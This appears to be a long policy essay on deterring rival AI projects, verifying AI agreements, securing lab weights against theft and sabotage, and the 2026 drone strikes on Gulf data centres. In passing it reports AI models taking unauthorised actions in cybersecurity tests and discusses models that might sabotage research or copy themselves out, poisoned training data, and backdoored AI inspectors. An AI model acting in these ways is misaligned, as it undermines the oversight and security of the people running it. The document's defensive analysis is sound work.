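Some invented numbers show how often an alarm could be wrong. Suppose that 5 per cent of a rival's large AI projects are dangerous. An intelligence service raises the alarm for 80 per cent of the dangerous projects and, by mistake, for 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, 50 are dangerous, and 40 of these cause an alarm. The other 950 are harmless, but 95 of them cause an alarm too. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

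40 / (40 + 95) = 0.30

The service catches most dangerous projects, but about 70 per cent of its alarms are false because harmless projects far outnumber dangerous ones. If it raised alarms for only 1 per cent of harmless projects, there would be 9.5 false alarms on average, and about 81 per cent of all alarms would be right. Catching more of the dangerous projects would help much less. If the service caught 95 per cent of them but still raised alarms for 10 per cent of harmless projects, only a third of its alarms would be right.

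The difference could decide whether a government attacks. With s = 0.6, L = 100 and C = 30, the strike condition is met once q is above 0.5. Even if every dangerous project would end in disaster, an alarm that is right 30 per cent of the time would fall well short of this threshold, while one that is right 81 per cent of the time would pass it. More accurate monitoring would therefore prevent attacks on harmless projects but could make a government more willing to attack after an alarm.

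A frightened government would also take the same alarm more seriously than a calmer one. If it initially believed that 30 per cent of the rival's projects were dangerous, instead of 5 per cent, an alarm from the less accurate service would raise its estimate to 77 per cent. It would have the same evidence about the rival as the calmer government, but it would now think an attack worthwhile.

### The hair-trigger balance

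Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubted that intelligence on a rival's AI progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to strike. They therefore warned that MAIM would create a hair-trigger balance, in which each government would have to keep deciding whether the critical moment had arrived, knowing that the other was doing the same.

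Arnold describes how this could become a spiral. One government expects its rival to attack if the rival thinks that government is close to superintelligence, so it considers attacking first. The rival can reason the same way, which gives it a motive to attack even sooner. This can happen even if neither government is close to superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangerous in any race to superintelligence. They give the same reply to the charge that MAIM invites premature strikes. They think states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

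They are probably right about where the uncertainty comes from. But a policy of sabotage can add to it, because a lab that expects sabotage has more reason to keep its location, staff and methods secret. Whether MAIM improves matters depends largely on how soon it leads to inspections. Until then, it mostly gives governments a plan for acting on information they know is poor.

Sarah Kreps, also writing in the collection, thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what anyone else can do. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer, because it would shorten that period and give governments a common understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage disagrees in the same volume, arguing that speed is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Governments could, however, share more information without speeding up,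 and a faster race might leave them less time to share it.

### Open Skies

Hendrycks and colleagues take the Open Skies Treaty as a model for mutual observation. President Eisenhower proposed the idea in 1955, and the Soviet Union rejected it as a licence to spy. NATO members and former members of the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty in 1992, and it took effect ten years later. It allowed them to fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory at short notice and take photographs. Officials from the observed country went along on the flights, the treaty limited how sharp the pictures could be, and all the members could get copies.

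The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia left in December 2021. The treaty is still in force among the remaining members, but China never joined, so neither of the two leading AI powers belongs to it.

Flights over data centres would add little to what satellites already show. The overflight model is useful because the observed country knew exactly what the visitors could photograph. Countries in an AI agreement would also need to know exactly what inspectors could see, but the information would be much more sensitive, such as records of what the chips had computed.

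The politics are less encouraging than they were in 1992. According to Uppsala University (2026), governments made no new arms-control agreements with verified compliance in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight. Uppsala University concludes that verification requires mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability. The United States and China may soon be that vulnerable to each other, but they have little mutual trust.

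Nuclear policy faces similar conditions. Because Russia opposes intrusive inspections, the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes to verify limits by remote sensing, with the cooperation of the observed country. This could work for missile silos, which don't move. It could also help to count and measure data centres, but the observing country would still need another way to find out what was happening inside them.

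### Checking where the chips are

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warned that states might agree on rules for AI but fail to reach a treaty because nobody could check compliance. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, gave inspectors two tasks: to confirm that declared work is what its owner claims, and to rule out large amounts of undeclared work. The study covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so smaller companies and university labs would mostly be left alone.

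Each country would begin by declaring its large data centres, the chips in them and the work it planned to do. Inspectors could then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras so that none could be removed unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately, since it needs access rather than new technology. They favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because few factories make the chips. A secret data centre may be hard to find, and better methods of distributed training will let many separate sites work as one.

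Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. In practice the chip would be closer than that, because signals move more slowly through cables. A smuggler could delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away but could not make it seem nearer. Several servers in different countries would narrow down the area.

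This check depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. A state that extracted the key could put it in another device near the server, and that device would respond in the chip's place while the real chip ran somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect that chips would need better protection against tampering. The check also does not show what the chip is doing.

### Checking what the chips are doing

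A data centre would account for its computing by keeping a record of every job and letting inspectors test parts of that record. Developers regularly save copies of the weights during training. If inspectors have one saved copy, the training data and the code, they can repeat the next stretch of training and see whether they get the next copy. A company that had used the chips for something else would have trouble producing a convincing series of copies.

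Inspectors would not need to repeat all of the computation. Suppose a company has falsified 10 per cent of a record that consists of 1,000 stretches, and inspectors repeat 20 of them at random, which takes 2 per cent of the original computation. The chance that they find at least one false stretch is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. If the company has falsified only 1 per cent of the record, the chance falls to 18 per cent. This example is invented, and the chances would be lower if repeating a false stretch did not always expose it. Baker and colleagues list reliable detection as an open problem, because a company could design its data and code to fool the test.

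The work would also have to be done in a data centre secure enough for both countries to trust with their secrets. Scher and Thiergart say this would be hard to achieve.

Even an honest record will leave some computing time unexplained. A site with 100,000 chips provides 10 million chip-days over 100 days. If its records account for 95 per cent of these, 500,000 chip-days are unexplained. If a forbidden training run needed 2 million chip-days, the site could not have done it alone, but four such sites together could have. Inspectors would need to know how well the sites could work together on a single run.

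Restricting the connections between chips can limit how well they work together. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group but very slow links to the outside. Such a group could still send text to customers, but it could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates that training across many groups requires. Inspectors would have to watch the cables but not read any code, which makes this one of the more attractive options.

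External devices could reveal more. A network tap copies the data passing between chips so inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Inspectors can also use analogue sensors to measure things such as power use and check whether the declared jobs account for the total. Another design puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed suitable taps, sensors and tamper-proof cases among the things somebody had to design, manufacture or find.

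Employees are another source of evidence. Training a frontier model takes a large workforce, and some workers may report a violation or contradict each other in interviews. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though they would work less well against a small group of loyal insiders. They might also work less well in China, where the state could punish an informer severely.

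The table gives rough judgements of how ready each method is.

| Method | What it could show | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spying | Sites, power supplies, some plans | In use | Little reliable information about computing |
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Whether declared chips are in place | Usable now, with permission | Chips that nobody declared |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Mostly usable now | Loyal or frightened staff |
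| Chip location checks | The general area where a chip is | Workable in principle, but existing chips need better security | Stolen keys |
| Security features in chips | What code a chip has run | Early versions on sale | Probably too weak against a determined state |
| Records with partial re-running | Whether declared work took place | Proposed methods with unsolved problems | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
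| Network taps and sensors | Whether traffic and power fit the declared work | Designs, some perhaps using existing parts | Tampering |
| AI inspectors | Whether a project complies | Mostly an idea | Both sides must trust the inspector |

Baker and colleagues think all six of the approaches they studied could eventually provide meaningful evidence. Because the approaches are largely independent, a cheat would have to evade several at once. In the false-alarm example, requiring agreement from a second check with the same error rates would raise the chance that an alarm was right from 30 to 77 per cent, if the two checks' errors were unrelated. But both checks would flag only 64 per cent of the dangerous projects, so inspectors would also want to investigate some alarms raised by just one check.

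Verification is limited because inspectors can confirm that a rule is being followed without knowing whether it is a good one. Baker and colleagues say that even a perfect check on training compute would not show whether the compute limit had made anyone safer. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a Cold War case where physical measurement was enough. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had identical first stages, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons from their warheads, since an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one. There is no equivalent measurement of whether a model would be safe or useful in a war.

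### AI inspectors

An AI system might be able to read a rival's code, research notes and computing records, and then report only whether the project complied with an agreement. Both countries would inspect the system beforehand. It would run inside a sealed computer, and afterwards they would delete everything except its report. No agreement between governments can provide the same guarantee with human inspectors, because they remember what they have seen.

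Scher and Thiergart think AI inspectors could check complicated questions, perhaps including whether a lab had begun a recursion, without revealing the lab's secrets. They add that this requires favourable developments in AI technology. The inspected lab might trick the AI with misleading files. The country that trained the AI might have hidden an instruction in it, and nobody can yet examine a large model well enough to rule this out. Arnold worries that AI inspectors may not be good enough until one side has already passed the point that the agreement was meant to keep it from reaching.

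If the AI reports a violation but releases no evidence, the accused country will deny it and the accuser will have nothing to show its allies. The two governments would probably need a procedure for releasing some of the evidence in such cases, which would reveal secrets when relations are at their worst.

A single yes-or-no verdict reveals very little, but 20 well-chosen ones can together distinguish between about a million possibilities. Daley reports that researchers have shown how to measure and reduce the information leaked this way in six limited verification tasks. He says this does not show that the method would work across a whole agreement, against a state trying to defeat it.

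### Whether anyone can prove that nothing is hidden

Checks on declared sites cannot rule out an undeclared one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a secret data centre, and that a thorough search would find such a site 80 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. A second fruitless search would lower it to about 1 per cent, but only if it used different methods, because a site deep enough underground to escape one satellite would probably escape the next.

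Somebody therefore has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Daley compares this with the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so both sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. No scientist had calculated either number. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspections.

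Opponents of a treaty can use the remaining doubt against it. During the debates over a nuclear test ban, engineers knew that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large enough underground cavity. Opponents of the ban stressed how quiet such a test might be, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret. Daley expects the same argument over AI, with opponents presenting every imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that verification is impossible.

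The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that counting and capping suits weapons but not AI, which it regards as a general-purpose capability. It also thinks China would gain from an agreement that slowed everyone else while China tried to catch up. This is a serious objection to a limit on AI development, but a weaker one to an agreement that let both countries continue as they liked as long as they gave notice.

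Daley's main example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let a joint body monitor it. He thinks they might accept this if both expected to keep developing AI and neither expected a short lead to last. If a lead could become permanent, which is when both sides would have the most to fear, the leader would have no reason to agree, because giving notice would lose it its advantage.

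Daley settles for detecting serious cheating early enough to respond, rather than proving that there is none. This would require monitoring during training. If inspectors find a forbidden run only after the company has finished the model and copied it, the other country has had no warning. Daley also wants the two countries to test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists took two decades to do this for nuclear tests, which is far too slow for AI.

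### What inspectors would give away

Inspections that let a government see enough to be confident of another country's compliance may also show it weaknesses that it could exploit in a war. Daley summarises work by the political scientist Andrew Coe and Vaynman, who argue that this is a reason arms control is so rare.

Vaynman and Volpe explain that the problem is worse when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and when it is deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear technology mostly sits in a few specialised facilities, so an international inspector at a power station learns little about a country's tanks or its chemical industry. AI is used almost everywhere, and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones. They therefore place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, where checks thorough enough to be useful would expose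 more than governments could accept. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Vaynman and Volpe call the idea of an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI fundamentally flawed when applied to general-purpose models.

An inspector at an American data centre might learn which buildings served the intelligence agencies, how quickly the country could bring more chips into use, and where a single failure would stop everything. A rival could use that last piece of information to choose targets. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection that transparency may reduce a rival's suspicion while making the rival better able to attack.

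The strike condition shows how this could go wrong. Before an inspection, China might estimate s at 0.4 and q at 0.7, so that with L at 100 an attack would prevent an expected loss of 28. If C is 30, China holds back. The inspectors then map the site, which raises s to 0.6. If they find that the project is harmless, q might fall to 0.2, and the expected loss prevented by an attack drops to 12. But if they find nothing conclusive, q stays at 0.7 and the expected loss prevented rises to 42, which is more than C, so an attack becomes worthwhile. Inspections are therefore safest for a country that can prove its project harmless, while a country with a legal but ambiguous project has good reason to keep inspectors out.

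Verification researchers reply that inspectors don't need to see most of this. A tap or an AI inspector could report on compliance and withhold everything else, and location checks could reveal only a chip's rough location. Daley calls the required quality "filterability", meaning that the inspected country should be able to check for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, much as officials on an Open Skies flight could. He considers it a conjecture that anyone could achieve this for frontier AI against a hostile state.

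He also expects the pressures to reinforce each other. A country that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. The other country's politicians use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis doesn't solve this, because a system that is better at spotting a forbidden training run is also better at working out secrets from harmless records. A cautious government would have to assume that its rival might store those records and analyse them with stronger AI years later.

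Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" and agree to make military AI recognisable, rather than try to control AI itself. They could, for instance, run military AI on separate hardware or add technical marks that civilian models lack. Vaynman and Volpe point out that similar choices worked for missiles. Long-range missiles and rockets for launching satellites once looked alike, but by the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had put their missiles in remote underground silos while civilian rockets stayed above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

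That might well calm fears about drones or ships, but it is less useful for MAIM. The project a rival would most want to stop is a recursion, which could happen in a company's ordinary research cluster long before anyone used the results to build a weapon.

### Whether threats can win transparency

Even well-designed inspections need a rival's consent. MIRI objects that using threats of sabotage to win that consent is circular, because the threats can't work until inspectors can see whether the rival has crossed a red line.

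Hendrycks and Khoja think the move towards verification can start without cooperation. States already spy on each other and can disrupt each other's AI projects. These abilities would create enough fear and leverage to get governments to negotiate, and inspections would then gradually replace spying as the basis of deterrence. They also think states won't rush to set up verification without pressure.

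This answers part of the objection. A government can see a very large data centre without inspectors, and it knows whether its rival has refused to let them in, so it could make refusal itself the red line. But innocent countries may refuse too. Suppose again that 5 per cent of projects are dangerous, that 90 per cent of the dangerous ones would refuse inspection, and that 30 per cent of the harmless ones would also refuse, to protect their secrets. A refusal would then raise the chance that a project is dangerous from 5 per cent to only about 14 per cent. With s = 0.6 and L = 100, an attack would prevent an expected loss of about 8, far below a C of 30, so the rival would have little reason to believe a threat of serious sabotage.

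The two objections are connected because making inspections safer for the inspected country gives innocent countries fewer reasons to refuse, so a refusal becomes stronger evidence of danger. If only 5 per cent of harmless projects refused, a refusal would raise the estimated chance that a project is dangerous to almost 49 per cent. Technical work on limiting what inspectors see might do more to make MAIM's threats credible than developing new ways to carry them out.

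MIRI's way out of the circle is to threaten assets unconnected with dangerous AI, which seems unprecedented even to MIRI. A country that opened its labs under such threats might also show inspectors only what it wanted them to see.

Rewards could get inspections started without any threat. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, and that it might be able to sell more of them if it could verify how buyers used them. Lawfare notes that an AI company may also win more customers if independent reviewers can confirm that its products follow the law and protect data. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Regular chip deliveries would fit, since the seller could make each one conditional on location checks and inspections. But these checks would not show the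 United States a project that ran entirely on Chinese-made chips.

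## How well can AI labs and data centres be protected?

Inspectors who map a rival's data centre gain less useful information if the site is hard to break into or disable. How hard that is depends on what the attacker wants. A thief wants to copy a model's weights, or the research behind them, without disrupting operations. A saboteur wants the project to fail without anyone knowing why. A government that no longer cares about secrecy can blow up the building. Locks, staff vetting and careful network design help against thieves and saboteurs but do almost nothing against a missile.

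### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of lab security uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. The report focuses on weights because they are what the spending on training produces. It cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimate that running a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief who has the weights avoids the training cost and can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

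RAND defines each level by the strongest attackers that a lab could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Independent layers of defence | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | – | Ordinary precautions |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | – | Good password and email security, weights on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal hackers, disloyal employees | 2 | Several people approve sensitive access, software that makes weights hard to copy |
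| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | 4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights during use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone |

Security is layered because a good attacker will get through some of the layers. If each layer stopped half of the attempts that reached it, two layers would let through 25 per cent, four about 6 per cent and eight about 0.4 per cent. But these figures hold only if the layers fail independently. An employee with legitimate access may already be past several layers, and a flaw in software that all the layers share could let an attacker through every one.

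RAND's experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL4 and SL5 are therefore better understood as informed guesses than as tested standards.

A lab also becomes less secure if its defences stay the same while attackers improve. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored hacking operations and individuals. If so, defences that would have stopped a criminal gang in 2024 may not stop one now.

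### What the top level demands

The most detailed account of the top level, SL5, is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft that Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published in March 2026. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical groups include security engineers from frontier labs. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Its main example of a lab that would need SL5 is one approaching fully automated AI research, which is also where the red line proposed under MAIM would fall.

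Such a lab would do its research on an air-gapped network, with no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in still more isolated enclaves within it, which would run only code that staff had tested and signed. The buildings would follow many of the American government's rules for rooms that hold its most secret intelligence, including shielding to stop outsiders picking up stray radio signals from the equipment.

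The chips would have to keep weights encrypted until they are used, even if an attacker had taken over the rest of the computer. Today's chips don't fully do this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of their protection, and that commercial designs assume no attacker has physical access to the hardware. New security features take years to develop, so a lab that wants them in 2029 has to ask chipmakers for them now.

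One of the more persuasive defences, and among the simplest, is to physically limit the speed of each enclave's outgoing connection so that stealing the model's weights takes too long. A 2-terabyte model would take about 27 minutes to leave over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, but 185 days at 1 megabit per second, which would give the defenders time to notice even if everything else had failed.

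However, the same narrow connection has to carry the model's answers. If each user receives text at 200 bytes per second, 1 megabit per second is enough for only 625 people at once. A million simultaneous users would need a connection fast enough for a thief to copy the weights in under three hours. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about limits on output. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and badly damage legitimate use.

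Thiergart and colleagues partly avoid the problem by assuming that a lab near full automation will earn more from using its models internally than from selling access to them. That may be right, but a company with millions of paying customers will be slow to act on it.

Slow connections protect research secrets even less. A rival with plenty of chips might well prefer to steal a new training method rather than a model. The method might fit into 10 kilobytes of code, which would get through the 1-megabit connection in less than a tenth of a second. An engineer could also remember it. In a later report, RAND describes such "algorithmic insights" as far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

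### How far the labs have got

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that the labs would probably need help from the national security agencies to do so. A year later Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, gave a rough estimate of the labs' levels in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights (Thiergart, 2025). She put most frontier labs at the end of SL2 and on their way to SL3, and thought that a few might have started on SL4 and some were still much further behind. The estimate was her own, because labs don't publish their levels.

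Anthropic has published more about its defences than most AI labs. It first released a model under its "ASL-3" standard in May 2025, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). ASL-3 is part of Anthropic's own scale, separate from RAND's SL3, and covers misuse of models as well as theft.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described how it protects the weights of these models. A second employee has to approve requests for access. Work computers run only software the company has approved, and people with special privileges must sign in again every hour. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems.

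These measures are meant to stop most attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic explicitly excludes state programmes that target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". These insiders include anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore doesn't cover the employees best placed to steal the weights. Since RAND expects an SL3 lab to withstand insiders, Anthropic was probably between SL2 and SL3 at that point.

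Some of Anthropic's security failures in 2026 were ordinary ones that took nothing like a billion-dollar intelligence operation to cause. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts a reported breach in April, in which unauthorised users reached the Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. In March, a misconfigured website system had revealed information about the same model early, and Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.

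Less information is available about other companies. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, reviewed their public commitments in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. At the time, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures for comparable models. Both companies may be doing more than they promised.

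### Whether SL5 could arrive in time

The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach the top security level within six months of deciding to. It does not expect them to operate at that level all the time. Its first draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to put in place, such as buildings, hardware and the ability to vet staff.

That schedule looks late given Anthropic's expectations. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company considers it plausible that by early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or at least dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including AI research. If that happened by early 2027 and SL5 arrived on schedule, a lab might spend one to two years doing the work that most needs SL5 without having it.

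Anthropic has wavered on whether isolation is practical. It set out to build a small imitation of its research environment under extreme security, to learn how much money and time isolated networks would require and how much they would reduce productivity. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company moved the deadline from May to September so that staff could concentrate on more ordinary improvements. In May it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

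By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure how much they reduced productivity. It planned to run some models for users in isolated environments "in the near future". It had done little on the matching physical security, but that month it added the physical security of data centres to its goals because it was building more of its own. This is a real advance on the scepticism of May, but building a prototype is still far from moving a whole company's research behind an air gap.

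Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and he thinks the government should own them and let companies help operate them. Frontier data centres already cost tens of billions without this protection, so his estimate does not show how much security would add. He would start with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. In an emergency, a pilot site could also secure a model that was found to be dangerous only after training.

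### Insiders

Someone who works at a lab can get past many of the defences that keep outsiders out. Thiergart gives the example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on confidential chip designs, even though Google has a better reputation for security than most companies.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted that the number had to fall to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or impossible. Software that lets researchers run experiments on a model without ever letting them copy it reduces the conflict, because many more of them can then work with the model safely.

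The SL5 draft sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity. Employees at the most sensitive level would be interviewed, along with people who know them, and would accept close monitoring and restrictions on what they do after leaving. Nobody would be alone with the most sensitive equipment. If one in 200 vetted employees secretly worked for a foreign intelligence agency, the chance that two employees paired at random were both spies would be one in 40,000. The actual protection would be weaker, because an agency with one spy inside might influence who works with whom, and because a colleague who has approved fifty harmless requests may not read the next one properly.

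Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private version of government security clearance, but leave open whether it is strong enough. Unlike a government, a company can't search intelligence files or compel anyone to answer questions. But Thiergart said in her talk that American clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that many of its technical staff are not American citizens. Excluding all non-citizens would protect some secrets, but the industry would lose staff who produce them.

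AI systems are also becoming insiders, because a model that writes code and runs experiments has access that a company would normally give only to trusted staff. The SL5 draft notes that most defences against spies would also help against a model that tried to sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers, but it leaves measures specific to that danger to later versions. Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests in two incidents, which the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blamed on "a failure of operational security" as well as faults in the models. Thiergart thinks strong containment could hold a superintelligence for a time, but not indefinitely.

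### The cost to research speed

Nearly every measure that makes theft harder also slows research. Staff wait for approvals, cannot install the tools they want and cannot see what other teams have found. Thiergart believes that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would be too expensive for an AI company. She also doubts that the best engineers would agree to live next to a data centre in the desert. The SL5 draft allows offices away from the data centre, for instance in San Francisco, if they meet the same standards and connect over encrypted lines.

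Whether strict security is worth the delay depends on how much theft it prevents. Suppose a lab has a six-month lead and would lose all of it if a rival stole its work. If security slowed research by 20 per cent, the lab would fall 2.4 months behind its own schedule in a year. That is 40 per cent of its lead, so the security would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of theft that year by more than 40 percentage points. If it slowed research by only 5 per cent, the cut would need to exceed 10 points.

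This is why Anthropic's measurements of lost productivity matter, although its October update gives no figure. The calculation leaves out the harm that a stolen model could do to everyone else. Nevo argues that companies spend too little on security partly because they bear only a fraction of this damage. They also fear falling behind competitors who neglect security. He recommends developing the tools now without requiring labs to use them yet, which would cost money but not slow anyone down.

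### Sabotage is a different problem from theft

RAND's 2024 scale measures only protection against theft. A lab could in principle reach a high level on it and still be easy to sabotage. For example, a slow outgoing connection makes it harder to steal terabytes of data, but it doesn't stop a saboteur, who may only need to insert a few lines of code.

The SL5 draft aims to keep the lab's important assets secret, unaltered and available. Signed code, inspections of incoming hardware and varied equipment help to keep the assets unaltered. For example, the draft calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on each line between sites, so that one hidden flaw cannot defeat both.

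Training data is the hardest thing to check, because labs need enormous amounts of it and much of it comes from outside. An attacker could plant material that looks harmless but teaches the model to misbehave in certain circumstances. An air gap offers little protection against this, because the lab itself brings the data in. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until both software and people have examined it. They admit that the best available methods cannot reliably catch a sophisticated attacker, and whether anyone can build better ones is among their main open questions.

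Another defence is to check the finished model. As part of its roadmap, Anthropic built a prototype that tests whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. The check should reveal whether someone secretly replaced or altered the weights after training. While building it, the company began signing all text passed between its internal systems, which exposed one very rare, harmless fault. The prototype can't detect a model that learned the wrong thing during training, because its weights would be the ones the lab meant to use.

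A lab could look for tampering during training by rerunning random parts of its own computation. Anthropic hopes to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, with AI systems searching them for suspicious behaviour. After an attack, a lab could use such records to find out when the interference began, then return to a saved copy of the model from before that point.

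Thiergart worries more about the delay sabotage would cause than about the damage. An attack just as automated research was taking off might set the victim back only days or weeks, but an evenly matched rival could use that time to get permanently ahead. Recovering quickly would then matter as much as keeping saboteurs out. Labs can practise recovery, so it is odd that so little of the public discussion is about it.

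### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Until 2026, physical attacks on commercial data centres were mostly hypothetical. Before sunrise on 1 March, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain the same morning. Banking, payments and other business and consumer services failed in the UAE and the wider region. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives the fullest analysis of the attacks and describes them as the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure.

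Iran's Revolutionary Guards told state media that they had wanted to identify the sites' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. After the strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published the Guards' list of "legitimate targets", which included offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia.

RUSI thinks Iran very probably hit the UAE sites on purpose, since its other strikes had been fairly precise and a data centre is a large target. It is less convinced by Iran's stated reason, because Iran almost certainly did not know whether the American or Israeli armed forces were using those buildings and so could not have counted on hurting them. RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten foreign investors away from the Gulf, impose costs on American companies, use up its enemies' air defences and make the war felt in daily life. Nobody outside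 Iran's leadership can say which of these motives mattered most.

Commentators also disagree about whether the strikes were lawful. Some regard them as unlawful attacks on civilian property. RUSI says a data centre that serves an army can be a lawful target, but only if the attacker distinguishes it from civilian ones and the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. An attacker can hardly make that distinction, because cloud companies don't publish customer lists and constantly move work between buildings. RUSI also doubts that the harm would have been justified even if the sites had been doing military work. It adds that American and Israeli physical and electronic attacks had damaged civilian infrastructure in Iran, including digital infrastructure.

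The case shows that a state can put a modern data centre out of action with a few fairly cheap drones and doesn't need advanced missiles. Guards and fences, which make up most of a commercial site's physical security, gave no protection against them.

The Iranian case is a much poorer guide to whether a nuclear power would attack another's AI project. Iran was already at war, so it already faced most of the consequences that C represents in the strike condition. China or the United States would have to start a war, or risk one, to strike the other. The UAE and Bahrain also lack nuclear weapons and are within easy reach of Iranian drones, while an ocean separates the United States from China.

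An outage of some days was enough for Iran's purposes, but someone trying to stop a superintelligence would need to cause far more lasting damage. On the other hand, Amazon could advise its customers to move their work to other regions, while a large training run is harder to move than a bank's website, and a hit on one part of a site could halt all of it.

### Air defence

A government could put air defences around its most important data centres. This would help against drones, but perhaps less than one would expect. If the defences shot down 95 per cent of drones and an attacker sent 30, there would still be a 79 per cent chance that at least one got through. The defences would have to stop more than 99.6 per cent of drones to cut that chance to 10 per cent. One drone would not destroy a site with many buildings, but it might hit something that takes months to replace.

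Shooting down drones can cost far more than the drones themselves, but still little compared with the value of the site being defended. Suppose each drone costs $40,000, each interceptor costs $1 million and the defender fires two at every drone. Stopping 30 drones then costs $60 million, which is fifty times what the attacker spent but only 0.15 per cent of the value of a $40 billion site. The supply of interceptors is a more serious limit than their cost. Factories make them slowly, and cities and air bases need them too, which is presumably why RUSI includes running down those stocks among Iran's aims.

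A great power would have better weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course on the way. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from these missiles. They give no evidence for this, but it is probably true if it means that nobody can guarantee protection.

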